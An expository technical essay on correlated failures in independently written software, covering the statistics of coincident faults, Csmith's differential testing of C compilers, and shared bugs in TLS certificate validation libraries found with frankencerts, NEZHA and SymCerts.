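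Bishop reports that some pairs of faults in PODS never caused failures together, because the fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. At least one program therefore always gave the right answer. Similarly, if one certificate checker erred only by accepting invalid certificates and another only by rejecting valid ones, every mistake by either would produce a discrepancy.

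Such cases are no reason to assume a negative covariance elsewhere. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation for the programs in the 1986 experiment. They found a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify the assumption for a real system.

### From joint failures to discrepancies

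A tester without an oracle can detect a failure only when versions disagree. If two versions that fail on the same input always give the same wrong output, they disagree only when exactly one of them fails, which has probability 2θ(1 − θ).

| θ on this input | Both right | Versions disagree | Both wrong, no discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
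| 0.95 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Two programs are most likely to disagree on an input when half of all programs get it wrong, and disagreement becomes rarer as that share moves toward 0% or 100%. An input that 5% of programs get wrong produces as many discrepancies as one that 95% get wrong. These rates apply across newly written pairs of programs, since running the same pair on the same input again would repeat the first result.

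Wrong outputs can also differ. Let *s* be the probability that two versions that both fail on an input give the same wrong output. Averaged over all inputs,

P(versions disagree) = 2E[θ] − (1 + *s*)E[θ²]

P(both give the same wrong output) = *s*E[θ²].

In the original example, where θ = 0.3 on 1% of inputs, at least one of two versions fails on 5,100 inputs in a million. All 5,100 produce a discrepancy if *s* = 0, but only 4,200 do if *s* = 1, and the 900 joint failures go undetected.

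Popov and Littlewood use these two extremes as limits on what comparison testing can achieve. At *s* = 0 it is as good as testing with a perfect oracle. At *s* = 1 it improves each version but not the pair. If the testers in the example could run every possible input and correctly fix every fault the discrepancies revealed, then in the worst case each version's failures would drop from 3,000 per million to 900. The joint failures would stay at 900, so the two versions would fail on exactly the same inputs.

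### Short outputs and long ones

The probability *s* that a second failing program gives the same wrong output as the first depends partly on how many outputs are possible. *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, by Kim, Vouk and McAllister, describes a voting method that assumes one of *r* possible outputs is correct and that a failing program is equally likely to give any of the other *r* − 1. Under these assumptions, *s* = 1/(*r* − 1).

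With a yes-or-no output, *r* is 2 and *s* is 1. With a single decimal digit, *s* is 1/9. A program can also print a checksum, a number calculated from many of its internal values so that a change in any of them will almost certainly change the result. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so two unrelated errors would almost never produce the same one.

The assumption that all wrong outputs are equally likely is unrealistic, however. Two programmers who make the same mistake will usually get the same wrong checksum, however long it is. Suppose that a share *c* of joint failures comes from equivalent mistakes that give identical outputs, and that the rest follow the equal-likelihood rule. Then

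*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(*r* − 1).

*s* is practically equal to *c* for a long checksum, but it is 1 for a yes-or-no output, whatever *c* is. If *c* is 0.2 in the example, comparing checksums would miss 180 of the 900 joint failures, and comparing yes-or-no answers would miss all 900. A longer output reveals different bugs that happen to affect the same input, but does little to reveal the same mistake made twice.

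Kim and colleagues also ran twenty programs from NASA's navigation project, which return decimal numbers with a huge range of possible values. The number of distinct outputs was usually much smaller than the number of programs. Correct programs also return matching values, so we can infer little about *s* from this alone. However, five of the twenty programs each failed on 58% of the inputs in one set of 500 tests, and the same five each failed on 59% in another. This suggests a shared fault, although equal failure rates do not prove it. Kim and colleagues chose programs that had not yet gone through acceptance testing so that there would be plenty of failures to study.

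Testers normally accept small rounding differences between decimal outputs, so some wrong answers count as equal to right ones. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the correct answer is 3.5, give or take 0.1, and five programs return 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.3. Only the first is acceptable, but if the comparison allows differences of slightly more than 0.1, all five agree and the tester finds no error.

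### What nobody has measured

The model describes averages over all the programs that people might have written, so a particular pair that does much better or worse than average does not refute it. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two programs that fail on completely different inputs even though they come from a population in which θ is constant.

Estimating θ for even one input requires many separately written programs, but real projects seldom have more than two or three. Littlewood contrasts this with hardware, where engineers can observe many identical pumps in a few operating conditions. Even large experiments give only rough estimates. If 1% of all possible programs would fail on some input, there is a 76% chance that none of 27 programs would fail on it (0.99²⁷ = 0.76), and the estimate of θ would then be zero.

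The excess of joint failures over chance also depends on which inputs the tester uses. In the original example, two versions fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts. If the tester ran only the hard 1% of inputs, θ would be 0.3 on all of them, and the versions would fail together with probability 0.09, as independence predicts. The correlation would disappear, although joint failures would be a hundred times more frequent than before. Ratios such as the almost tenfold excess of 1986 and the 3.7-fold excess of 2026 therefore depend on both the programs and how the inputs are generated, and do not measure how differently the programmers think.

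The model also assumes that versions fail independently once the input is fixed. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that even supporters of N-version programming might see this as an unattainable ideal. Shared code violates the assumption, and Popov and Littlewood show that testing both versions on the same test suite generally does too. When implementations share code or a test suite, E[θ²] probably underestimates how often they fail together.

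## Why did Csmith find no shared wrong answers among C compilers?

In three years of testing compilers with Csmith, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output for a Csmith program. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler. By contrast, programs written by students in 1986 and by coding agents in 2026 failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. C compilers might be expected to do the same, since many groups have written them from one standard.

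Csmith found no shared wrong answers among C compilers, which is good evidence that separately written software can go wrong in different ways. However, Csmith tests only part of the C language, and compilers have shared wrong answers outside that part.

### Programs with one meaning

Comparing compilers works only if each test program has a single correct result. C99, the version of the standard that Csmith follows, has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. It also has 52 kinds of *unspecified* behaviour, where the compiler may choose, for example, which function argument to evaluate first. A Csmith program must never execute undefined behaviour, and its result must not depend on the compiler's choices.

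Csmith builds each program piece by piece from a grammar for part of C. At each step it picks a construct at random, such as a loop or an assignment, and discards the new piece if it could give the program more than one meaning. For example, in `p + func()`, if `func` might change `p`, the sum depends on which side the compiler evaluates first, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else. To detect such conflicts, it tracks what each function and expression may read or write, and where each pointer may point.

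Some hazards depend on values that are unknown until the program runs, so Csmith adds checks for these hazards to the program. It replaces arithmetic that could overflow with calls to small wrapper functions that check the operands first, and it forces array indices into range.

Just before it ends, the program prints a checksum of its non-pointer global variables. The testers compile the program with several compilers and compare the checksums. They compare only compilers whose target machines use the same integer sizes, because the C standard lets these sizes differ.

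The checksum reflects only the final state of the program. Yang (2014) points out in *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers* that a compiler can get one write to a variable wrong and a later write can then hide the error. He considered printing checksums as the program ran, but thought this could change how the compilers behaved and hide other bugs.

### Different internals, different mistakes

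A compiler usually has three parts. The front end turns the source code into an *intermediate representation*, the compiler's internal form of the program. The middle end optimises this form, and the back end turns the result into machine instructions. Yang and colleagues suggested that Csmith found no shared wrong answers because most compiler bugs are in passes that work on intermediate representations, which differ greatly from one compiler to another.

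The bugs they found in GCC and LLVM, including crashes, were in the following parts.

| Compiler | Front end | Middle end | Back end | Location unknown | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 0 | 49 | 17 | 13 | 79 |
| LLVM | 10 | 75 | 74 | 43 | 202 |

Of the 225 bugs with a known location, 215 were in the middle or back end. Another compiler would be unlikely to share these bugs, as an example from LLVM shows. LLVM could shorten the test "x equals c1, or x is less than c2" to "x is less than c2", which is correct when c1 is less than c2. But LLVM compared the two constants as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a very large positive number. It therefore treated 0 as less than −3 and shortened "x equals 0, or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3". When x is 0, the original test is true and the shortened one is false. Nothing in the C standard would lead a developer to this mistake,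 so GCC would share it only if a GCC developer had made the same slip in the same optimisation.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, had half-expected to find shared failures. Compiler writers learn from the same textbooks and papers, so a subtle error in one could have spread to every compiler that followed it, but he found no case of this.

Regehr also guessed why the 1986 experiment came out differently. He thought more of the difficulty in the missile programs was in the parts that directly implemented the specification, so programmers were more likely to go wrong in similar ways. This is only partly convincing, since Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults. But the specification did require every programmer to check the same fifteen conditions. Developers of optimisers choose for themselves which optimisations to perform and how, so they have fewer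 problems in common.

The table supports the explanation less than it appears to, because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to find bugs in the middle end. They tuned its 80 probabilities by hand for this purpose and left out source code variations that compilers remove early, such as extra parentheses. They describe Csmith as rather poor at finding departures from the standard, which would include most bugs that come from misreading it.

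Csmith found a few mistakes in how compilers applied the standard's rules. CompCert, a compiler whose developers mathematically proved much of it correct, had six bugs in an unproved part of its front end. One made it treat a signed comparison as unsigned. No unrelated compiler gave the same wrong answers in these tests, but six bugs are too small a sample to show much about front ends in general.

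### What a count of zero can rule out

The true rate of shared wrong answers could be above zero even though Csmith found none. Suppose a fraction *p* of miscompilations (cases where a compiler silently produces incorrect code) also occur in another of the compared compilers, with the same wrong output. The probability of seeing no shared case among *n* independent miscompilations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*.

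Yang and colleagues reported 95 bugs that made a compiler generate wrong code, 29 in GCC and 66 in LLVM. The upper bound on the proportion of such bugs that are shared is therefore 3/95, or about 3.2%.

Counting miscompiled programs instead of bugs would give a much smaller but misleading bound, because a single bug can miscompile thousands of programs. Even the 95 bugs are not a random sample, since testers tend to find the most common bugs first.

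We can also infer little from the bound about silent shared bugs, which cannot be among the 95. Whether we can infer anything depends on how common the mistake is. If each of three compilers independently makes a certain mistake with probability θ, the mistake occurs in exactly two of them 3(1 − θ)/θ times as often as in all three.

| θ | Exactly two compilers wrong | All three wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
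| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.1% | 27 |
| 0.3 | 18.9% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 24.3% | 72.9% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

If mistakes shared by all three compilers were common and had a low θ, the testers should have seen many more mistakes shared by only two. They saw none, so mistakes with a low θ that all three share are probably rare. This doesn't rule out mistakes that practically every compiler writer makes, because all three compilers would be likely to share them.

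CompCert provides some further evidence that the other compilers did not share optimisation mistakes. Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing it and found none of the middle-end bugs they had found in every other compiler. If all the ordinary compilers in a comparison had made the same optimisation mistake, CompCert would have been the odd one out, and a person checking the program would have found CompCert's answer correct. This evidence does not extend to misreadings of the standard, because CompCert's proof shows only that it follows its developers' formal description of C.

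The Csmith result also can't be compared directly with the 1986 count of coincident failures, because Yang and colleagues looked only for identical wrong outputs. The outputs were checksums, so compilers could fail on the same programs quite often without ever producing the same wrong checksum.

Some coincident failures probably occurred. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues ran a million programs through many versions of GCC and LLVM. LLVM 2.4 produced wrong code for about 7.5% of them and GCC 4.3.0 for about 0.04%. Even if these failures were independent, we would expect nearly 30 programs to be miscompiled by both versions. Yang and colleagues don't give a count of coincident failures, so we can't tell from their data whether there were more than we would expect by chance.

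In *C Puzzle: Double Trouble*, Regehr also describes a program that GCC and Clang both compiled inconsistently. Two tools for analysing C programs, KCC and Frama-C, classified it as well defined, but when compiled with GCC it printed 1 at one optimisation level and 0 at the next. This does not establish that the two compilers had the same bug, and a tester who compared optimisation levels would have noticed the change.

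### The parts of C that Csmith avoids

In 2011, Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, unions (which Yang later added), recursion, function pointers or dynamically allocated memory. It also did not try to test functions that take a variable number of arguments, such as `printf`. Regehr thought it entirely possible that compilers share failures in complicated and little-used parts of the standard, such as variable arguments and floating-point rounding modes.

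Avoiding undefined and unspecified behaviour leaves another gap. Csmith's developers had to decide what the standard leaves open, and where its text was unclear, the safe choice was to leave out programs that depended on it. This kept false alarms out of their bug reports, but it also excluded the programs on which compiler writers were most likely to have misread the standard in the same way.

Three cases from outside Csmith's range show what it could have missed.

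### Four compilers against Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2010, Regehr wrote a C program that searches for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* between 1 and 1000 such that *a*³ = *b*³ + *c*³. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any solution. If the program finds one, it prints "Fermat's Last Theorem has been disproved." Otherwise it starts the search again, so it should run forever without printing anything.

With optimisation on, the Intel, Sun and Open64 compilers and Clang 2.7 all produced programs that stopped and printed that the theorem had been disproved. When Regehr changed an earlier version of the program to print the values of *a*, *b* and *c* as well, the compilers generated the full search, which never ended.

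The search function returns 1 if it finds a solution, and it has a `return 0` after its endless loop. The compilers removed the `return 0` because the program could never reach it. They also assumed, without proof, that the loop would end. The only exit left was the `return 1`, so the function returned 1.

These four compilers had different intermediate representations, but the programs they compiled still printed the same wrong line. All four were built on the assumption that an optimiser may delete a loop with no visible effect without first proving that the loop ends. The explanation that Yang and colleagues gave does not cover this case, because the mistake came from that shared assumption rather than from a slip inside one optimisation.

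GCC and Wind River Diab, a compiler heavily used for embedded software, kept the endless loop. A tester who compared only the other four compilers would have seen complete agreement. Adding GCC and Diab would not necessarily have exposed the error. In their million-program experiment, Yang and colleagues accepted a test only if every compiled version finished within five seconds. They would have discarded Regehr's program because the correctly compiled versions never finished. Elsewhere they mention that Csmith found compilers that wrongly made endless programs terminate, but they don't say which compilers or whether any of the resulting programs printed the same result.

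Whether this was a bug depends on how one reads the standard. Regehr's follow-up, *Compilers and Termination Revisited*, quotes a requirement that, at program termination, the data written to files must match what the source program would have produced. If "program termination" refers to the compiled program, the four compilers violated the requirement, because their compiled programs printed a line that the source program never prints. If it refers to the source program, the requirement never applies, because the source program never terminates. Regehr preferred the first reading but concluded that the standard was flawed. LLVM's developers considered the behaviour a bug and fixed it. As far as Regehr knew, the other vendors had no plans to change their compilers. The draft of the next C++ standard explicitly allowed compilers to assume that such loops end.

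Under Regehr's reading of the C standard, this is a confirmed bug shared by four compilers. The vendors interpreted the standard differently and considered all four compilers correct and the program surprising. Comparing more compilers could not have shown which reading was right.

### Reads and writes that disappear

C programmers mark a variable as `volatile` to tell the compiler that reading or writing it has effects outside the program. The compiler must then carry out every read and write of that variable in the source code, even if one looks pointless.

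In *Volatiles Are Miscompiled, and What to Do about It* (2008), Eide and Regehr tested thirteen C compilers and found that all of them sometimes miscompiled accesses to volatile variables. One example is code for a watchdog timer, which restarts a machine unless the software regularly signals that it is still running. In this example, the software signals by reading a hardware register and writing the same value back, which in C is `WATCHDOG = WATCHDOG`. GCC's version for the MSP430 microcontroller removed both operations, so the machine would keep restarting. Most compilers based on GCC 3.x made similar mistakes, which is unsurprising because they share code.

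A checksum might not reveal that a compiler has removed the read and write when a volatile variable is assigned to itself. In ordinary memory, the assignment leaves the variable's value unchanged, so the program prints the same checksum either way. Eide and Regehr therefore examined each program's reads and writes of volatile variables as well as its checksum.

Later, Regehr explained in *How to Write a C/C++ Compiler That Respects Volatile* why these bugs are so common. Each optimisation needs extra checks to keep it away from volatile variables, and developers have to remember to add them every time they write a new one. Eide and Regehr could avoid 96% of the failures from randomly generated programs by moving each volatile access into a small helper function, because compilers are already careful not to remove or reorder function calls. In *Volatile Bugs, Three Years Later*, Regehr wrote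 that compilers did not clearly seem to have improved much, though he had not measured this.

All thirteen compilers had volatile bugs, so it is plausible that several fail on the same program, but each may have failed on different programs. Regehr admitted that he and Eide had not spent any time looking for correlated failures. The volatile bugs therefore show a common weakness, but it is unknown how many of them are shared bugs in the strict sense.

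### A remainder that changed the standard

The smallest 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648, which C programmers write as `INT_MIN`. Dividing it by −1 gives 2,147,483,648, which is one too large for a 32-bit integer. The division leaves a remainder of 0, which is written in C as `INT_MIN % -1`.

*Compiler-driven language development* (Cuoq, 2012) describes a short program that calculates this remainder. Cuoq considers the program well defined under C90 and C99, with the result 0. When compiled with GCC and run on an x86-64 processor, it crashed because the `idiv` instruction calculates the quotient and remainder together and raises an error if the quotient does not fit, even when the program needs only the remainder.

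Regehr found that the Intel, Sun, LLVM and Microsoft compilers and several versions of GCC all generated more or less the same code. Their different intermediate representations didn't matter, because the compilers all used the same processor instruction.

A tester could in principle have caught this bug, because a crash is visible without any comparison and GCC produced the correct 0 when it could calculate the remainder during compilation. But Csmith was built not to trigger it. Yang and colleagues noted that C99 does not explicitly make `INT_MIN % -1` undefined but that most compilers treat it as undefined, and they gave this as one of the difficulties in writing their wrapper functions. So when they reported seeing no shared bugs, they had already identified a likely one and excluded it from their tests.

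The processor can also make compilers agree on programs that have no correct answer. Researchers testing Frama-C found several bugs in Csmith, some of which had let undefined behaviour into the programs it generated. Csmith had by then helped to find more than 400 compiler bugs, and nobody had noticed the undefined behaviour. Regehr thought this was because compilers are weak at exploiting it. Cuoq (2012), in *Why do signed overflows so often do what programmers expect?*, gave a different reason. The fastest instructions for handling ordinary numbers usually make overflowing numbers wrap round to negative ones, so compilers that just look for the fastest code tend to give the same result. Agreement between compilers is therefore weak evidence that the standard requires what they do.

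The dispute over the remainder `INT_MIN % -1` lasted for years. Morten Welinder, to whom Daney replied in *INT_MIN % -1* (2004), thought that the standard required 0 but that this would be slow on x86 processors, because the program would have to test for −1 at run time. In GCC's *Miscompilation of remainder expressions* (2007), Roberto Bagnara wrote that he had reported the bug for both GCC and Intel's compiler. Another message on the GCC mailing list described a disagreement over how to interpret the standard, which stated how quotient and remainder must fit together "if the quotient a/b is representable". The question was whether the remainder was well defined when the quotient was not representable. Regehr thought the more common reading was that the remainder is still 0.

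The C standards committee discussed `INT_MIN % -1` in October 2008. Bagnara (2009), in *Miscompilation of remainder expressions on CPUs of the i386 family*, forwarded a GCC developer's summary of the discussion. The general view was that the standard should not define the result, because doing so would slow down many programs and benefit very few, and that it was probably never meant to. C11, the next version of the standard, made both `INT_MIN / -1` and `INT_MIN % -1` undefined.

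Cuoq questioned how much overhead a correct implementation would have added. GCC could have checked whether the divisor was −1 and, if so, replaced the number being divided with −1. The result would then always be 0, since −1 divided by −1 leaves no remainder. This takes a couple of extra instructions, which GCC could omit whenever it could rule out the problem. Cuoq conceded that the change would cause trouble when a program needs both the quotient and the remainder. The summary of the committee's discussion does not settle the question because it gives no measurements.

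In a comment on GCC's bug report, joseph (2021), writing from the software company CodeSourcery, treated the C11 wording as a correction that also applies to earlier versions of the standard. On that view, the crash is not a bug even in a program written for C99.

A reader asked Regehr whether Csmith could be missing bugs that every compiler has. He agreed, and said the only remedy was to add more compilers and assume that one of them had got it right. He added that if all compilers agree, their behaviour is probably correct and the standard needs to be updated, and cited `INT_MIN % -1` as a case where this happened. This is a practical way to maintain a language whose users depend on existing compilers, but it cannot be a rule for testing, because if agreement makes an answer correct, there can be no silent shared bugs.

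## What do TLS certificate validators get wrong together?

We should expect TLS libraries to share wrong answers more often than C compilers do, and the published results contain plenty of examples. A TLS library only accepts or rejects a certificate, so any two libraries that judge the same certificate wrongly give the same answer. In the Csmith experiments, by contrast, the test programs printed checksums, so two unrelated compiler bugs were very unlikely to produce the same wrong output.

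### From a website to a trusted authority

A website proves its identity with a *certificate*, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A *certificate authority* (CA) signs the file to vouch for the link. Browsers and other clients trust a list of *root CAs*, which can authorise *intermediate CAs* to issue certificates as well. The client must therefore build a chain from the site's own certificate, the *leaf*, through any intermediate CAs to a trusted root. During certificate chain validation, the client verifies every signature, checks that today's date is within each certificate's validity period, and checks that every certificate above the leaf belongs to a CA.

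CAs can also attach limits to the certificates they issue, which the client must enforce. A *path length* of zero allows an intermediate CA to issue leaf certificates but not to create more intermediate CAs. A *name constraint* can restrict a company's CA to the company's own domain. A *key usage* field can restrict a certificate to certain purposes, such as signing software. A client that skips one of these checks may let an attacker impersonate a website, while an overly strict client blocks users from legitimate sites.

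### Eight libraries and eight million frankencerts

Most ordinary certificates follow the rules, so they seldom test these checks. Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014), in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, therefore made unusual ones. They collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the Internet and wrote a generator that fills most fields of a new certificate with values from randomly chosen real ones. The generator also adds up to ten *extensions*, the optional fields that carry limits such as path length and key usage, and sometimes changes whether an extension is marked critical. A client must reject any certificate with a critical extension that it does not recognise. The generator keeps the issuers' names consistent along the chain, because otherwise every library stopped before reaching the other checks.

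Brubaker and colleagues ran 8,127,600 of these frankencerts through eight libraries: OpenSSL, NSS (which Firefox uses), GnuTLS, CyaSSL, PolarSSL, MatrixSSL, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle. They found 208 discrepancies, each a different combination of error codes, and traced them to 15 root causes by reading the source code. The table below lists some of the problems and the libraries that, according to the paper, gave wrong results.

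| Certificate or chain | Correct answer | Libraries with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 certificate used as an intermediate CA | Reject | GnuTLS, MatrixSSL |
| Leaf for a domain outside the CA's name constraint | Reject | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Unknown critical extension | Reject | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Leaf whose key usage excludes TLS | Reject | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
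| Leaf that belongs to a CA, below an intermediate CA with path length zero | Accept | OpenSSL, PolarSSL, CyaSSL, NSS, OpenJDK, Bouncy Castle |

In the first row, unrelated mistakes produce the same answer. Version 1 is an old certificate format with no field to show whether the holder is a CA, so a client must reject such a certificate as an intermediate unless it can confirm the holder's status some other way. MatrixSSL skipped the check for old formats. The GnuTLS developers meant to accept version 1 certificates only for roots that the user already trusted, but two settings in the code did not match, so the library accepted version 1 intermediates from anyone. A tester who compared only these two libraries on version 1 intermediates would have seen them agree. They differ on version 2 certificates, which GnuTLS rejects and MatrixSSL accepts.

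When four of the eight libraries are wrong, as with key usage, a majority vote ends in a tie. A tester comparing two of the eight at random would have missed the fault 21% of the time, because both libraries have it in 6 of the 28 possible pairs.

In the last row, the majority is wrong. The path length does not count the leaf, so a leaf that belongs to a CA may follow an intermediate CA with a path length of zero. Brubaker and colleagues concluded that only GnuTLS applied this rule correctly. MatrixSSL also accepted the chain, but only because it ignored path lengths. Two of the six rejections had other causes, as explained below.

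NSS, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle rejected all sixteen kinds of certificate in the published comparison, so a tester who had used only those three would have found no discrepancy. The three libraries were probably right about nearly all of these certificates, but they shared a bug in rejecting the leaf in the last row, and the tester would have missed it. Brubaker and colleagues acknowledged that this could happen.

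Comparing the reasons for rejection can reveal faults that comparing accept-or-reject answers would miss. Every library should reject an expired certificate from an untrusted issuer, and NSS did, but it reported only that the certificate had expired. This was a serious fault because users often click through that warning. Libraries describe their errors differently, and some return only a generic one, so researchers first have to sort the messages into common categories. *Systematic Parsing of X.509* (2018) classified them as syntactic, validation or generic errors.

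### Better searches for disagreement

Later tools search for useful certificates instead of relying on chance. Mucert, for example, favours certificates that make OpenSSL run code it has not run before. In *NEZHA*, Petsios, Tang and colleagues compared mucert with frankencerts, starting both from the same 100,000 certificates. Frankencerts needed ten million inputs to find 10 distinct discrepancies. Mucert found 19 with 2,660 certificates, but took six days.

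Petsios and colleagues argued that a tool should track the paths taken through all the programs together, and illustrated this with two small functions that check a version number. Program A accepts 2, 4 and 6, while program B accepts only 4 and 6. Suppose the tester has already tried 7 and 0 and now tries 1. Every piece of code that runs on 1 has already run on 7 or 0, so a tool that looks only for new code discards the 1. Their tool, NEZHA, keeps it because neither earlier input sent A and B down this pair of paths. Adding one to it gives 2, which A accepts and B rejects.

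On TLS libraries, NEZHA found differences at 52 times the average rate of frankencerts and 27 times that of mucert. It even found 14 differences among OpenSSL and its forks.

RFCcert instead builds certificates from rules that its developers extracted from the RFCs. The tool transcert, from *Guided, Deep Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation via Coverage Transfer Graphs* (2020), again uses code coverage to guide the search. The paper also reports that the specification states the goal of chain validation ambiguously. As with C's rules on endless loops, comparing more implementations cannot resolve the ambiguity.

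These tools are much better than frankencerts at finding inputs on which libraries differ, but they still miss silent shared bugs.

### Extracting the checks from the code

*SymCerts* (Chau, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2017) uses *symbolic execution*, which can find bugs even when implementations don't disagree. Symbolic execution runs a program with placeholders in place of specific input values. At each branch, the tool records what must be true of the placeholders for the program to take that branch. When the program accepts or rejects the certificate, the recorded conditions describe all the certificates that would follow the same path to the same result. With placeholders everywhere, there are too many paths to manage, so *SymCerts* uses certificate chains in which only some fields are placeholders, and replaces the signature check with a stand-in that always succeeds.

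"SymCerts: Practical Symbolic Execution for Exposing Noncompliance in X.509 Certificate Validation Implementations" reports 48 instances of noncompliance with RFC 5280 in nine implementations, all small libraries for devices with limited resources. The implementations come from four code families: axTLS, MatrixSSL, wolfSSL (including its earlier version, CyaSSL) and mbedTLS (including its earlier version, PolarSSL, and a fork called tropicSSL).

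Chau and colleagues searched the recorded conditions in two ways, one of which was to look for missing checks. If the placeholder for the path length never appears in a library's conditions, the library cannot be checking the path length. This search needs only one library, so it works even if every other library omits the same check.

The other was cross-validation. Chau and colleagues took the conditions under which one library accepts a certificate and the conditions under which another rejects it, and used a constraint solver to look for a certificate that meets both. If one exists, they concluded, at least one of the libraries is wrong. Each comparison covers a whole class of certificates at once, which is much better than trying them one by one, but this is still differential testing, so it misses any mistake that the two libraries share.

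Chau and colleagues do not break down the 48 problems by method, but a count based on their descriptions matches the published total for every library. By this count, the search for missing checks found 35 and cross-validation found 12. The remaining one was a memory error in CyaSSL, discovered during symbolic execution. Nearly three-quarters of the problems could therefore have been found without a second implementation.

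### A silent shared bug in four code families

None of the 48 problems affects all nine implementations, and Chau and colleagues do not discuss bugs common to every library. But their results include a silent bug shared by four implementations. These four would accept a certificate meant only for signing software as proof of a website's identity, because CyaSSL 2.7.0, PolarSSL 1.2.8 and MatrixSSL 3.4.2 did not enforce key usage, and axTLS 1.4.3 did not recognise any of the standard extensions in the tests.

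These four libraries came out between 2011 and 2013 and belong to four different code families. A comparison of only these four would have shown no disagreement on this point. Brubaker and colleagues found the fault in three of them because they also tested OpenSSL, NSS and the two Java libraries, which rejected such certificates.

The search for missing checks caught the fault in CyaSSL and MatrixSSL but missed it in PolarSSL, where only cross-validation revealed it. PolarSSL read the key usage fields and checked that they were well formed, so their placeholders appeared in the conditions, but it ignored their meaning. If every library had read the fields and then ignored them in the same way, both methods would have missed the fault.

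Two newer libraries, wolfSSL 3.6.6 and MatrixSSL 3.7.2, did check one of these limits, but both made the same mistake. Each permitted purpose has an identifier made up of several numbers, and the eight bytes for "server authentication" are 43, 6, 1, 5, 5, 7, 3 and 1. Both libraries added up the bytes and checked whether the total was 71, instead of comparing them one by one. Swapping the last two bytes gives a different identifier with the same total, so both libraries would accept it as server authentication. The developers of both acknowledged the problem.

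Comparing implementations can expose part of a mistake and miss the rest, as another group of bugs shows. RFC 5280 allows certificates to give the year as two digits, where 00 to 49 mean 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 mean 1950 to 1999. Developers in three code families each put the dividing line in a different place. The next table shows the results, derived from the code that Chau and colleagues published.

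| Digits | RFC 5280 | axTLS | tropicSSL | MatrixSSL 3.7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2049 | 2049 | 2049 | 2049 |
| 50 | 1950 | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| 60 | 1960 | 1960 | 2060 | 2060 |
| 92 | 1992 | 1992 | 1992 | 2092 |

A tester who compared these three libraries would notice the disagreements over 60 and 92, but not the error at 50. If the developers of the other two then copied axTLS, which is right most often, all three would agree on every year and still get 50 wrong. That error would do little harm, since hardly anyone will present a certificate that expired in 1950. The error in MatrixSSL was more serious, because the library treated certificates that expired in 1995 as valid until 2095.

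### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Three of the nine implementations had also been in the frankencert tests, and Chau and colleagues found bugs in them that the random certificates had missed. For example, CyaSSL rejected a certificate at the exact second it became valid. Its developers had defined "less than" as "not greater than", which also includes "equal to". Chau and colleagues suspected that random certificates were unlikely to test such a boundary.

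Chau and colleagues also showed that some earlier conclusions were mistaken. Brubaker and colleagues had listed CyaSSL and PolarSSL among six libraries that wrongly reject a CA's certificate as the leaf when the certificate above it has a path length of zero. But this version of CyaSSL never checks path lengths, and PolarSSL checks only the one on the root certificate, so neither could have rejected the chain for that reason. Chau and colleagues thought that the frankencerts probably contained other errors. So at most four libraries shared the misreading (OpenSSL, NSS, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle), and Chau and colleagues analysed none of them.

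The same finding suggests that three libraries shared another fault that the comparison had revealed in only one. In the frankencert results, only MatrixSSL accepted a chain in which an intermediate CA with a path length of zero had created another intermediate CA. CyaSSL and PolarSSL do not enforce that limit either, so presumably they rejected the test chains because of some other defect in them. A frankencert can have several defects at once, and a library that catches one of them appears to have caught the others too. This resembles the error masking that Bishop described in reactor software, except that here it hides a shared bug by making two of the faulty libraries look correct.

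The 48 problems that Chau and colleagues found with SymCerts are a minimum, because their analysis had gaps. They reduced names to a single character to keep the analysis manageable, so they could not find mistakes in comparing long names. They also left out certificate revocation and the check that the certificate matches the website's name.

### RFC 5280 as an executable program

Chau and colleagues could not compare each library directly with RFC 5280, because the RFC is written in English and nobody had produced a complete formal version. *On Re-engineering the X.509 PKI with Executable Specification for Better Implementation Guarantees* (Debnath, Chau and Chowdhury, 2021) translates a widely used part of it into logical formulas. A program called CERES passes these formulas and the contents of a certificate to a constraint solver, which reports whether the certificate satisfies them.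 CERES takes about 0.46 seconds, roughly eleven times as long as an ordinary library, which is acceptable for a program whose main purpose is to test other programs.

Debnath and colleagues compared CERES with OpenSSL, GnuTLS and mbedTLS on two million real certificate chains and two million frankencert chains. OpenSSL and GnuTLS both accepted extensions in certificates of the wrong version, did not enforce exact length limits and accepted loosely encoded data. If mbedTLS handled these cases correctly, a majority vote among the three libraries would have marked it as the faulty one each time.

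One of those wrong versions is version 4, which does not exist. Brubaker and colleagues found 437 certificates labelled version 4 on the Internet and suspected an off-by-one error in the software that issued them, because the format counts versions from zero. *DRLGENCERT* (2018), which used deep learning to generate test certificates, reports that GnuTLS, NSS, OpenSSL and wolfSSL all accept version 4 certificates.

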